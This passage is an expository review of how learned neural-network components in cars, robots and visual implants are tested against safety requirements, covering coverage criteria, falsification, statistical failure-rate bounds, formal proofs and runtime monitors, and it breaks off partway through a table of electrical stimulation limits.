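# Testing learned components in cyber-physical systems and robots according to their safety requirements

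## Learned components, safety requirements and kinds of test

In a cyber-physical system, such as a car, train, aircraft, medical implant or robot arm, software senses and acts on physical processes. Engineers now use machine learning to build parts of these systems, called learned components. They fit a mathematical function, usually a neural network, to data instead of writing out the rules. An error in a learned component can injure someone, so the people who build and approve these systems need evidence that the component is safe enough for its job. Much of that evidence comes from testing.

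Much of software testing assumes that a human wrote the program's rules and that other humans can read them. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) trace the difficulty with learned components to this assumption. Programmers work deductively from rules to code, while a learning algorithm induces the rules from examples. A specification therefore has to cover the data and the training as well as the code, and most older standards do not fit learned components.

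Adaptive cruise control is an example of such a system. The car holds the speed the driver has set unless a slower car is ahead, in which case it keeps a safe distance. A neural network estimates the gap from a camera image, and a controller compares the estimate with the desired gap and adjusts the throttle or brake. The resulting change in speed alters the gap and therefore the next image. A neural network can also replace the controller. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) compares a conventional cruise controller, which predicts the motion of both cars a short time ahead, with one trained by reinforcement learning.

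### From a hazard to a requirement on the component

Safety engineers start from a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm. In cruise control, one hazard is a gap to the car ahead that is too short to stop in. Suppose an analysis of braking distances gives a minimum gap of 40 metres at a given speed, and the controller aims for 50. The system requirement is that the gap never falls below 40 metres. The network's requirement is that it never overestimates the gap by more than 10 metres, because at a true gap of 40 metres a reading above 50 would produce no braking. A real analysis would also allow for delays and for the car ahead braking hard. Underestimates cause needless braking, which is a hazard for the car behind, so they need a separate limit.

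Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, put this backward reasoning in general form. Let S be the set of safe states. From the controller, engineers compute the weakest precondition, meaning the least demanding condition on the controller's input that keeps the system in S. The perception component must then satisfy

perception(S) ⊆ wp(controller)(S),

or in words: whenever the current state is safe, the component's output must be good enough for the controller to keep it safe. In the example, "good enough" is "at most 10 metres too long". Rueß and Burton call these initial ideas that still need trials on demanding real systems.

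*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a more practical approach, a process for building the safety case, which is the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In one example, a car's detection component has to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. This is translated into requirements on the network, which must have a position error of at most 5 pixels in each frame and an accuracy of at least 0.93 in detecting people, over the lighting and body poses that occur in use. These figures are illustrative, and a real project would have to derive each of them from speeds, braking distances and camera geometry.

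A component's requirements also depend on the rest of the system. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector with an accuracy requirement of 80%, where the system compensates for errors by taking the majority result over a series of frames. If the detector is right in 80% of frames and its errors are independent, the majority result over five frames is right about 94% of the time. Errors in consecutive frames are rarely independent, however, because a pedestrian in a dark coat is about as hard to detect in one frame as in the next. In the worst case, the majority result is no more accurate than the result from a single frame.

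### What accuracy on held-out data leaves open

Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training. This is a useful check on whether the network has learned anything general, but it does not establish that the component meets its safety requirement, firstly because accuracy does not reflect the consequences of errors. Hawkins and colleagues give the example that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 does less harm than reading it as 70. Similarly, two gap estimators that are each within 10 metres on 98% of images are equally accurate by that measure, even if the remaining 2% of estimates are all too short for one and all too long for the other.

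An average can also hide a group on which the component does badly. The same guidance cites a DeepMind kidney-failure model whose training data came mostly (93.6%) from male patients. The held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples, so they share its gaps. *On the Use of Available Testing Methods for Verification & Validation* (Wotawa, 2021) shows photographs of "do not enter" signs that are bent, faded or covered in stickers. An autonomous car has to handle all of them, but few collections will contain every variant.

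Low accuracy, for its part, does not prove that the system is dangerous. A second sensor may catch the error, or tracking software may carry a pedestrian through a few frames in which the network missed him. So there is a distance between component and system in both directions, and two types of test fall on either side of it. A component test feeds the network fixed inputs and checks its outputs. In a closed-loop test the outputs affect what the component senses next. If the cruise-control network reads slightly long, the car creeps forward, and the next images come from a gap shorter than any in the recorded data. A component test on recorded images cannot produce that sequence. (Researchers have compared the two directly, mostly in simulated driving.)

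Closed-loop tests can run in a simulator, on the real hardware with simulated surroundings, or in the finished system. Tests closer to the real system cost more but rely on fewer assumptions. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a robot's mapping software can give very different results in a simulator and on a physical robot, in part because simulators often model sensor noise, such as lidar reflections, poorly.

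### Deciding whether a test passed

Every test needs an oracle, a way to decide whether the observed behaviour was correct. For a component test the oracle is normally a human label, which can be wrong. Hawkins and colleagues report a study of retinal images in which the same model had 30% fewer measured errors when three specialists settled the test labels by discussion instead of by majority vote.

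Closed-loop tests of vehicles have an easier oracle, time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. A value of zero is a crash, and testers can set a small positive value as the limit for a near miss. Wotawa notes that testers of AI cannot always automate the oracle in this way. This is called the oracle problem. Without such a measure, somebody would have to write down the right answer for each of a million new inputs.

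Metamorphic testing avoids part of this problem by checking relations between outputs. Wotawa gives the example of the sine function, where sin(x) must equal sin(x + 2π) for every x, so a tester can find errors without knowing any value of sin(x). For the gap estimator, a sensible relation is that a mirrored image should give the same distance. However, outputs can satisfy these relations and still be wrong. A program that returned cos(x) instead of sin(x) would pass the first test, and a network that always returned 50 metres would pass the second on every image.

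### Five test designs

Ten thousand simulated drives without a collision can support very different conclusions, depending on how somebody picked them.

| Test design | Where the cases come from | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A list of items, each of which needs a test | The tests exercised these items |
| Falsification | An automated search for a violation | A violation exists |
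| Representative sampling | Random draws, in the proportions that occur in operation | The failure rate is below a stated bound, at a stated confidence |
| Exhaustive or formal checking | Every input in a region, by enumeration or by proof | No violation exists in that region |
| Monitoring in service | Operation itself | The system detects stated violations as they arise and can respond |

### Coverage of code, and of conditions

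Coverage began with ordinary programs, and a three-line one is enough to show the main criteria:

```
brake = False
if gap_short and (closing or lead_braking):
    brake = True
```

| Test | gap_short | closing | lead_braking | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | brake |
| 2 | false | true | false | no brake |
| 3 | true | false | false | no brake |
| 4 | true | false | true | brake |

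Statement coverage means that every line has run at least once, which test 1 achieves alone. Branch coverage means that every decision has come out both true and false, which tests 1 and 2 achieve together. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 to 4 achieve this because the result changes between tests 1 and 2, which differ only in gap_short, between tests 1 and 3, which differ only in closing, and between tests 3 and 4, which differ only in lead_braking.

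If the programmer had typed "not lead_braking" by mistake, Tests 1 and 2 would still give the right results, but Test 4, in which the car ahead brakes before the gap has begun to shrink, would fail. MC/DC requires only a modest amount of extra testing. According to the software-testing company LDRA, it needs at least n + 1 tests for n conditions, compared with 2ⁿ for all combinations. For six conditions, that is a minimum of seven tests instead of 64. But if the programmer had left lead_braking out altogether, no criterion based on the code would have required a test of it, and only a test written from the requirements could have found the omission.

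In aviation, tests of the most critical software must achieve MC/DC before the software can be approved. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, describe this rule as second-best, because no one had found an objective test measure of software quality. Conclusions about quality are risky unless every possible input is tested, but structural coverage gives at least one measure of how complete the tests are.

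The behaviour that matters in a neural network depends on its weights, which code coverage does not measure. For example, a program might read an image, pass it through a network with a few million stored weights and return a distance. One image runs every line, and the code has hardly any branches, so the same test would score 100% even if the weights were random numbers. Wotawa, summarising two experiments in which he took part, finds some use for code coverage in testing how developers configured a network (the type of neurons, the number of layers), but none in testing a whole neural-network library.

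Testers have responded by changing the list of items to cover. Some list activation states inside the network, as in neuron coverage. Others list conditions of use, such as weather, light and road type. Ten such attributes with three values each have 59,049 combinations, too many to test on most budgets, so Rueß and Burton point to criteria that count only combinations of a few attributes at a time. For pairs of attributes, there are 405 combinations to cover, and each test covers 45 of them.

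Tests built this way can find serious failures. Wotawa describes a simulation study, done with two colleagues, of an automated emergency braking function. The 319 test cases, which the team generated by combining features of the surroundings, produced 9 crashes and 30 critical situations. In one crash, the car braked for the vehicle ahead, let a first pedestrian pass from the left, and hit a second who came from the right. Nearly 3% of the cases ended in a crash, but this is not an estimate of the crash rate on the road, because the team chose the cases for their combinations of features, which don't occur in the same proportions in real traffic.

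### Searching for a violation

Falsification searches directly for failures instead of working through the list. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines it as finding a sequence of disturbances x for which the system's behaviour f(x) lies outside the specification ψ. In cruise control, x could be the speed of the car ahead over one minute, and ψ the set of runs in which the gap stays above 40 metres. The search needs a cost function to guide it, such as the smallest gap in the run minus 40 metres. The algorithm simulates a speed profile, computes the cost and adjusts the profile to lower the cost. If the cost falls below zero, the run is a counterexample that engineers can replay.

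The value of a search that finds no failure is more doubtful. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) treats a system as safe if a finite exploration finds no failure, or if the estimated failure probability stays below a threshold. These two criteria differ greatly in strength. Rueß and Burton observe that when search methods find no violations, they usually give no explicit level of confidence that none exist. Yusuf and Gaaloul allowed their search tool 30 runs of up to 300 simulations for each requirement. If these runs, up to 9,000 simulations in total, find no violation, the controller may meet the requirement, or the search may have missed the conditions under which it fails.

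*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that search algorithms tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave other ways of failing unexplored. Finding a counterexample also doesn't establish how often that failure would occur.

### How many cases without a failure

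For a claim about frequency the cases have to be a representative sample, drawn in the proportions in which conditions occur in operation. Suppose that each case fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below p, testers need a sample so large that a system failing at rate p would rarely get through it:

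(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it turns the inequality round:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence (C) that the failure rate (p) is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 test cases, or about 30,000, without a single failure. At 95% confidence and small p, the number of cases needed is n ≈ 3/p. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,000 cases to support the same claim, and it must be planned that way from the start.

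The formula is simple, but its assumptions are hard to meet. The cases must be independent. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but because they show the same road in the same light, they count as far fewer than 30,000 independent cases. The sample must also match the conditions of operation. If 1% of driving happens at night, a matching sample of 30,000 cases has about 300 night cases, and even with no failures among them, the bound for night driving is only about 1 in 100.

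The system must also stay the same. Once developers retrain the network on failures from the test, the old sample is no longer fresh evidence. Hawkins and colleagues would keep verification data away from the development team altogether. The oracle must detect every failure, because if it misses half of them, the true bound is twice the stated one.

Hayhurst and colleagues object to the whole approach because, they write, the usual statistical methods of quality assurance work for physical devices but do not apply to software. They have a point, because a deterministic program given the same input either always fails or never does. Only the inputs vary, so the rate p describes the program under a stated pattern of use, and a bound from one city in summer does not carry over to another in winter. This makes the method harder to apply to learned components, but I see no substitute for it when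 the requirement is a rate.

 

The method is impractical when the target failure rate is very low. Rueß and Burton mention a target of less than one hazardous behaviour in 10⁹ units of operating time. If the unit is an hour, the formula gives three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Simulation can shorten this by producing dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality and reducing their weight in the results to compensate. The estimate then depends on how well the engineers know the true frequencies and how accurate the simulator is.

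### Checking a whole region, and watching the system in use

If a component takes only a few numbers at limited precision, testers can try every combination instead of sampling. This is impossible for images, since even a picture of ten by ten pixels with 256 shades of grey has more than 10²⁴⁰ variants. Testing only the points of a regular grid is not an adequate substitute, because unsafe inputs can lie between them. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network for predicting stopping distance that behaves safely at all but three points of an evenly spaced grid. A slightly coarser grid might have missed all three, and further tests are still needed to establish how far the unsafe areas around them extend.

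Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover the inputs between tested points. The proof holds only for the property and input region that the engineers specified, and these may differ greatly from the safety requirement. Hawkins and colleagues note that proving an image keeps its classification when pixel values change by less than 0.06 gives little evidence of how the network performs in rain. Rueß and Burton add that the methods typically do not scale to networks with millions of neurons, and that a proof about an idealised network can miss rounding errors in the network that runs on the system.

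Developers monitor systems in service because they expect some failures to get past every earlier test. A runtime monitor checks the system's inputs or outputs during operation and can reject a result or switch to a safer alternative. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, developers have verified a pedestrian detector for daylight only, so the car measures the light level and returns control to the driver when the level drops too low. The Simplex architecture, which Rueß and Burton describe, pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler one that engineers can certify in advance, and a decision module switches between them.

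A monitor can detect only the failures that show up in the signal it uses. One common signal, the distance between the current input and the training data, indicates no uncertainty for a training image that the network gets wrong. The fallback also has to be fast enough. Emergency braking leaves no time to hand over to a driver, so the fallback has to be another automatic controller, and both that controller and the switch to it need their own tests.

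## Neuron coverage on image and steering networks

Since code coverage does not measure a neural network's weights, researchers needed something else to count. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, chose neurons. Each neuron adds up the outputs of the previous layer, multiplied by learned weights, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most popular one, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test:

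NCov(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

Here T is the set of tests and N is the set of all neurons. On ten random road images, three steering networks reached 100% line coverage but only 2.5% to 3.9% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75.

Neuron coverage is based on an analogy with program testing. A bug in one branch of a program stays hidden until a test enters that branch, and Pei and colleagues suggest that a network's learned rules can stay hidden in the same way. In their example, one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. A picture of a clown activates both, and if the network mistakes the clown for a car, a test set without red noses won't reveal the error. But neuron coverage counts neurons one at a time, so an ordinary face and a red car would together cover both neurons without testing the clown.

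Testers can use a coverage score to guide a search for failing inputs, to measure how varied a test set is, or to decide when to stop testing. Each use needs different evidence, and the last matters most for a safety case.

### Three inputs and six neurons

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, give an example network that is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three neurons:

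a₁ = ReLU(4x + y)
a₂ = ReLU(−2y)
a₃ = ReLU(−x + y)

b₁ = ReLU(2a₁ − 7a₂ + a₃)
b₂ = ReLU(3a₁ + 6a₂ − 5a₃)
b₃ = ReLU(−a₁ + 4a₂ + 9a₃)

Three of their inputs give these outputs:

| Input (x, y) | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | Neurons covered so far (t = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 5 of 6 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 6 of 6 |

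Three tests are enough for 100% coverage, and the calculation does not use the correct answer for any of them. If the tester raises the threshold to 1, the same three tests cover only a₂, b₁, b₂ and b₃, and the score falls to 67%.

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, object to using one threshold for every neuron, because some neurons vary widely and others hardly at all. Their criteria start from the lowest and highest output that each neuron produced on the training data. For k-multisection coverage, they divide this range into k equal sections and count the sections that the tests reach:

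KMNCov(T, k) = sections reached / (k × |N|)

Suppose that training produced outputs from 0 to 3 in the first hidden layer and from 0 to 10 in the second, and that k is 4. Each section is then 0.75 wide in the first layer and 2.5 wide in the second. The three inputs reach two sections of every neuron except b₂. They reach only one section of b₂, because its outputs of 1.2 and 0 both fall in the lowest section and its output of 12 lies outside the range. Coverage is therefore 11 of 24 sections, or 46%. With 1,000 sections per neuron, one of the settings Ma and colleagues used, three inputs could cover at most 0.3%.

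Neuron boundary coverage measures the share of regions outside the neurons' training ranges that the tests reach. Each neuron has one region above its range and one below, so the small network has 12 regions. The output of 12 from b₂ falls in one of them, for a score of 8%. The highest possible score is 50%, because the training minimum is zero and a ReLU output can't go below that. A tester who sees a low score therefore has to work out whether the tests are poor or the remaining regions are impossible to reach.

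### MC/DC for pairs of neurons

Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself, to neural networks. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Under their sign-sign criterion, two tests cover a condition neuron and a decision neuron if both neurons change on/off state between the tests and no other neuron in the condition neuron's layer does.

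By this definition, the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) cover the pair a₁ and b₁. Neuron a₁ goes from on to off, and the sum in b₁ falls from 0.8 to −14. Neurons a₂ and a₃ don't change state. The sum in a₂ goes from 0 to 2, but Sun and colleagues count a neuron as on when its sum is zero or more, so a₂ is on for both inputs.

However, losing a₁ is not enough to switch b₁ off, because it lowers the sum by only 0.8, to exactly zero, which still counts as on. The remaining drop of 14 comes from a₂, which stayed on but grew. In ordinary MC/DC, holding a true/false condition fixed removes its influence on the comparison. A neuron that stays on can still change by any amount, so the neural criterion doesn't guarantee that one neuron alone caused the switch. Sun and colleagues add three variants that also track changes in value, but the tester has to decide how large a change counts.

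Sign-sign coverage is still more demanding than neuron coverage. A neuron cannot switch between two tests without being on in one of them, so tests that cover every neuron pair also activate every neuron. Sun and colleagues tried the criterion on ten networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Their generated tests covered between 86.7% and 100% of the neuron pairs, and between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples, meaning two nearly identical images to which the network gives different labels. But the generator also minimised the difference between the two images, so the results do not show how much the criterion contributed beyond a search for close pairs.

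### Making steering networks disagree

DeepXplore, the tool that introduced neuron coverage, uses it to guide a search for new test images. Its oracle compares the answers of three networks that do the same job, so nobody has to label the images. If one network gives a different answer from the others, at least one of the three is probably wrong.

For the driving experiment, Pei and colleagues trained three variants of DAVE-2, an Nvidia network design that turns a camera image into a steering angle. They used 101,396 images from a public driving dataset and held out 5,614. The three networks scored between 99.91% and 99.96% on the held-out images, measured as one minus the mean squared error in the angle.

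The search starts from a held-out image on which the networks agree. The tool picks one network j at random, and also a neuron n that no test has activated yet. It then changes the image to increase

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x), summed over all k ≠ j.

In this formula, F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence in the original answer c, and f_n(x) is the output of the chosen neuron. The first two terms push network j away from the answer while the others keep it, and the last term pushes the unused neuron towards activation. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. Because the networks are differentiable, the tool can calculate how each pixel affects the total and move the image a small step in that direction, again and again, until the networks disagree. (The paper writes the objective for classifiers, and describes disagreements in steering as one network turning left where another turns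 right.)

Without further limits, the search could produce images no camera would take. Pei and colleagues therefore allowed only three kinds of change: lightening or darkening the whole image, covering one rectangle, or adding small black patches like dirt on a lens. In the main experiment, which used only the lighting change, 2,000 starting images led to 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements for the three networks. In one case, a network correctly steered left along a bend but steered right, towards the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

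These numbers are striking for networks that score almost perfectly on held-out data, and changes in light are certain to occur on a road. But they come from a component test on single images, so the experiment does not show how long a wrong steering angle would last, or whether the car would leave its lane before the next frames corrected it.

Looking for disagreement also misses any mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues consider such mistakes unlikely because most networks are built and trained independently. That argument is weak for their own steering networks, which are variants of one design trained on the same images. If those images included few wet roads at night, all three networks could fail in the same way on such roads.

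### Coverage as a search guide

The steering result comes from a search with two goals, so it doesn't show how much coverage contributed. Pei and colleagues isolated the effect of coverage on handwritten digits by running the search with the coverage term (λ₂ = 1) and without it (λ₂ = 0), three times each from 2,000 starting images.

| Run | Neuron coverage, without → with the term | Disagreements found | Average change from the starting image |
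|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 |

The coverage term reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14% in every run. Pei and colleagues accept this reduction in exchange for diversity, since many disagreements may have the same underlying cause. That's a reasonable aim, but they measure diversity as the total difference in pixel values between a generated image and its starting image. An image can differ greatly from its starting image and still cause a disagreement for the same reason as all the others. To test whether the coverage term finds more distinct causes, somebody would have to group the disagreements by cause and count the groups.

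Later tools kept this approach but changed the criterion. According to *RobOT* (2021), a paper on testing networks for robustness, DeepHunter makes random changes to chosen inputs, guided by the DeepGauge criteria, and ADAPT switches between several strategies to raise the same scores. A criterion can be useful for this purpose without measuring safety, as long as the search finds more failures, or more varied ones, than it would in the same time without the criterion.

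The evidence on that point is mixed at best. Li and colleagues published *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* in 2019. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2020) found that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs, and that coverage can even correlate negatively with fault detection, according to the summary in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 paper also cites studies in which higher coverage did not always go with a better model, and in which coverage methods were often less effective than adversarial attacks.

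Naturalness suffers because a neuron that ordinary images leave inactive may respond to a pixel pattern that no lens would produce, and a search rewarded for activating that neuron will generate the pattern. A failure on such an image has little bearing on a safety requirement that covers driving in rain, fog and low sun. Limits on the allowed changes, such as the lighting rule in the steering experiment, help keep the tests relevant, but they come from knowledge of the road rather than from the neurons.

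### Whether higher coverage means more failures

Ma and colleagues offer the main early evidence that coverage under a finer criterion rises when a test set gains inputs meant to cause failures. They measured the coverage of standard test images, added the same number of adversarial images and measured again. On LeNet-4, a small network that recognizes digits, one attack raised boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%, and coverage of the regions above the training range from 13.5% to 27.7%. On ResNet-50, a much larger network for photographs, another attack raised boundary coverage from 4.1% to 11.5%. DeepXplore's original neuron coverage hardly changed in the same comparison.

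The second test set contained all 10,000 digit images from the first plus 10,000 more, so its coverage could only stay the same or rise. Ma and colleagues report no control in which they added 10,000 ordinary images instead. Some of the increase may be due to size alone, but probably not all of it, because different attacks added the same number of images and had very different effects.

Ma and colleagues added 10,000 images from the Carlini/Wagner attack, which changes images as little as it can, to the tests for LeNet-4. Coverage of the regions above the training range stayed at 13.5% on LeNet-4 and at 14.9% on LeNet-5, a slightly larger digit network, even though the attack had altered all these images to make the network fail. The finest k-multisection score did rise on LeNet-4, from 39.7% to 50.1%, so whether the images increase coverage depends on which criterion the tester picks. Ma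 and colleagues caution that higher coverage does not necessarily reveal new defects, in networks or in ordinary software.

All inputs that take the same path through a program execute the same instructions, so testing one gives some evidence about the others. A neural network, by contrast, computes every neuron on every input, and its output depends on the exact combination of their values. Two images can therefore put each neuron in the same part of its range and still lead to different decisions.

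### Coverage as a measure of diversity

Neuron coverage is easier to justify as a rough measure of a test set's variety. Pei and colleagues ran 100 pairs of images of the same digit and 100 pairs of images of different digits through LeNet-5, which has 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 of them. Pairs of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and pairs of different digits shared 45.9. A test set with all ten digits will therefore tend to cover more neurons than a set of the same size with only one digit.

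Neuron coverage could be useful when labels are expensive, because calculating it doesn't require them. A team with 100,000 unlabelled road images and money to label 1,000 could choose the ones that add most to coverage. These would probably be more varied than 1,000 random images, but they would not be a representative sample.

Yuan and colleagues (2023) tried to build a better measure in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. They set out eight design requirements. A criterion should describe a neuron's continuous output without cutting it into sections, reflect correlations between neurons, and take account of how the outputs in a layer are distributed and how dense they are. It should also be able to use knowledge from the training data, run efficiently on modern hardware, update as new tests arrive, and have no settings for the user to choose. Their criterion, Neural Coverage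 or NLC, uses the covariance between neurons, a measure of how far two outputs vary together. For a layer l with m neurons,

NLC_l = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

and the total is the sum over all layers. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, NLC did better than the older criteria.

Kim and colleagues found that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage criterion. For example, adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring tests that do not raise the score, but the final score then depends on the order of the tests. If the +5 and −5 tests come first, the score rises from 25 to 62.5, and if they come last, it stays at 100.

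To measure the effect of test order, Kim and colleagues ran the same test images through three networks in 20 random orders. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On the larger ImageNet collection, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%, so two teams could run the same tests on the same network and report scores about 10% apart.

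The review also concludes that NLC only partly meets two of its own aims. One is to reflect correlations. These two covariance matrices describe different patterns among three neurons:

```
4 1 0        4 0 2
1 4 1        0 4 0
0 1 4        2 0 4
```

In the left matrix, the middle neuron is correlated with both of the others, which are not correlated with each other. In the right matrix, the first and third are correlated and the middle one is independent. The entries of each matrix add up to 16, so both get the same NLC score. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant instead, which is 56 for the left matrix and 48 for the right, but they acknowledge that this would not fix the other problems. NLC is also meant to capture information from every layer. In their measurements, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total in every case, so the score barely reflects the rest of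 the network. They recommend reporting each layer separately.

Kim and colleagues also dispute the experiments behind NLC. To compare criteria, Yuan and colleagues decided in advance that 10,000 real images should score higher than sets of the same size or larger made by adding random noise to only 100 images. Kim and colleagues object that no single ranking of diversity exists, because two images that look alike to a person can produce very different activity in a network. They compared average patterns of neuron activity and found that a noisy set made from 100 well-chosen images came close to the full test set.

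The objection is right in general, but it is weaker where a safety requirement determines which differences matter. For a pedestrian detector, 10,000 noisy copies of 100 street scenes still cover only 100 scenes, however the neurons respond. An average over all images can also look right while the one child behind a parked van is missing.

Yuan and colleagues had also assumed that sets of adversarial images should score higher than the ordinary test set, and that the ordinary set should score higher than slightly altered images that the network still reads correctly. Kim and colleagues reply that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different things, since a set of extreme cases can reveal many faults but leave ordinary use untested. They checked the second assumption with 101 deliberately damaged versions of a network. The ordinary images exposed 44 of them and the altered images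 exposed 46. The difference is too small to prove that the altered set is better, but it undermines the assumption that the altered set must be worse.

They have no such objection to Yuan and colleagues' experiment using NLC to guide test generation, and they call it properly designed. They accept that NLC can still be useful for this purpose, although falling scores remain a problem. A search only needs a score it can try to increase, and that score doesn't need a maximum.

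Other measures assess the inputs more directly. Kim and colleagues report that one of these, input distribution coverage, correlates strongly with fault detection. It compresses each image into a short list of features and counts which combinations of features the tests contain, much as testers count combinations of weather and road type. Surprise coverage compares a test's neuron activity with the activity seen in training, and divides the distance into a fixed number of bands so that the score has a maximum.

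Any such correlation should be interpreted carefully, because larger test sets usually cover more items and find more faults. Kim and colleagues propose comparing criteria by how their scores change across a series of test sets, each containing the one before. This shows whether a criterion is sensitive to stronger tests. To establish whether coverage itself predicts faults, researchers would also have to compare test sets of equal size, preferably on developers' real mistakes. Kim and colleagues note that no comprehensive benchmark of such faults exists yet.

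### Coverage as a stopping rule

A rule for when to stop testing needs a target and a reason to believe that a system that reaches the target is safe enough. NLC has no maximum that could serve as a target. Yuan and colleagues advise developers to raise the score as far as they can, but Kim and colleagues point out that this gives no guidance on when to stop.

Basic neuron coverage has a maximum, but it is far too easy to reach. DeepXplore brought the three steering networks to 100% from 12 starting images, in about 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop. That figure excludes the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate. In these networks, the excluded layers include the last ones before the steering angle. If a standard had required only full coverage of the remaining layers, testing could have stopped there, but the same tool went on to find more than 1,700 disagreements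 for each network. A stricter criterion, such as 10,000 sections per neuron, has the opposite problem. The standard 10,000 test images covered less than 40% of the sections on each of the three digit networks that Ma and colleagues tried, and nobody can tell how many of the remaining sections real images would reach.

More fundamentally, neuron coverage does not depend on how often each kind of input occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. Both sets could have the same neuron coverage, because one cat is enough to cover a neuron that responds to cats. Wiesbrock accepts that tests based on a network's structure can point to systematic errors, but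 argues that they do not address whether the network is valid for its intended use. He also argues that rules for ending a test must be statistical.

That conclusion fits requirements stated as a failure rate. If a requirement forbids a particular output, a proof or a check of every input can also justify stopping. Neuron coverage provides neither a failure rate nor a proof, and Pei and colleagues state that DeepXplore cannot guarantee that a network satisfies a safety property.

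## Visual implants and limits on electrical output

Some safety requirements, including some for visual implants, are simple enough to write as a few inequalities on a component's output. Visual implants give some blind people a crude form of sight by stimulating the retina or the visual cortex with electrical pulses. In the Argus II, a retinal implant that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2013, a camera on a pair of glasses sends video to a processor on the patient's belt. The processor turns the image into a pattern of pulses and sends it by radio to an array of 60 electrodes on the retina, 55 of them active. The patient sees spots of light, called phosphenes.

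Too much electricity can hurt the patient or damage tissue. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Probable Benefit* warns that a processor programmed for another patient can cause discomfort from overstimulation. It also says the long-term effects of stimulation are unknown and may include deterioration of the retina or optic nerve.

The Argus II processor uses conventional filters such as edge detection. Researchers want to replace these with a neural network called a stimulus encoder. The size, shape and brightness of a phosphene depend on the pulses and on the nerve fibres near the electrode, so copying bright pixels to the nearest electrodes can give a distorted picture. The encoder learns to choose pulses that are likely to produce the image the patient should see. In *Fuzzing the brain*, Downing, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested several of these encoders for unsafe output, using software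 models of the implants and their users.

### Four limits on the pulses

Each electrode delivers a train of pulses with a frequency f, in hertz, and an amplitude a. Every pulse has a positive and a negative phase, each lasting p milliseconds, so that the charges balance. Downing and colleagues wrote the safety requirement as four constraints:

| Constraint | Safe when | Retinal limit | Cortical limit |
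|---|---|---|---|
| Each pulse fits into its period | 2p ≤ 1000/f | Depends on f | Always met, because f and p are fixed |
| Charge per electrode | p × a ≤ ε₁ | 0.628 µC | 0.0204 µC |
| Total current at one moment | Σ a ≤ ε₂ | 6 mA | 3.6 mA |
| Number of active electrodes | count of (a > 0) ≤ ε₃ | 100 of 225 | 30 of 60 |

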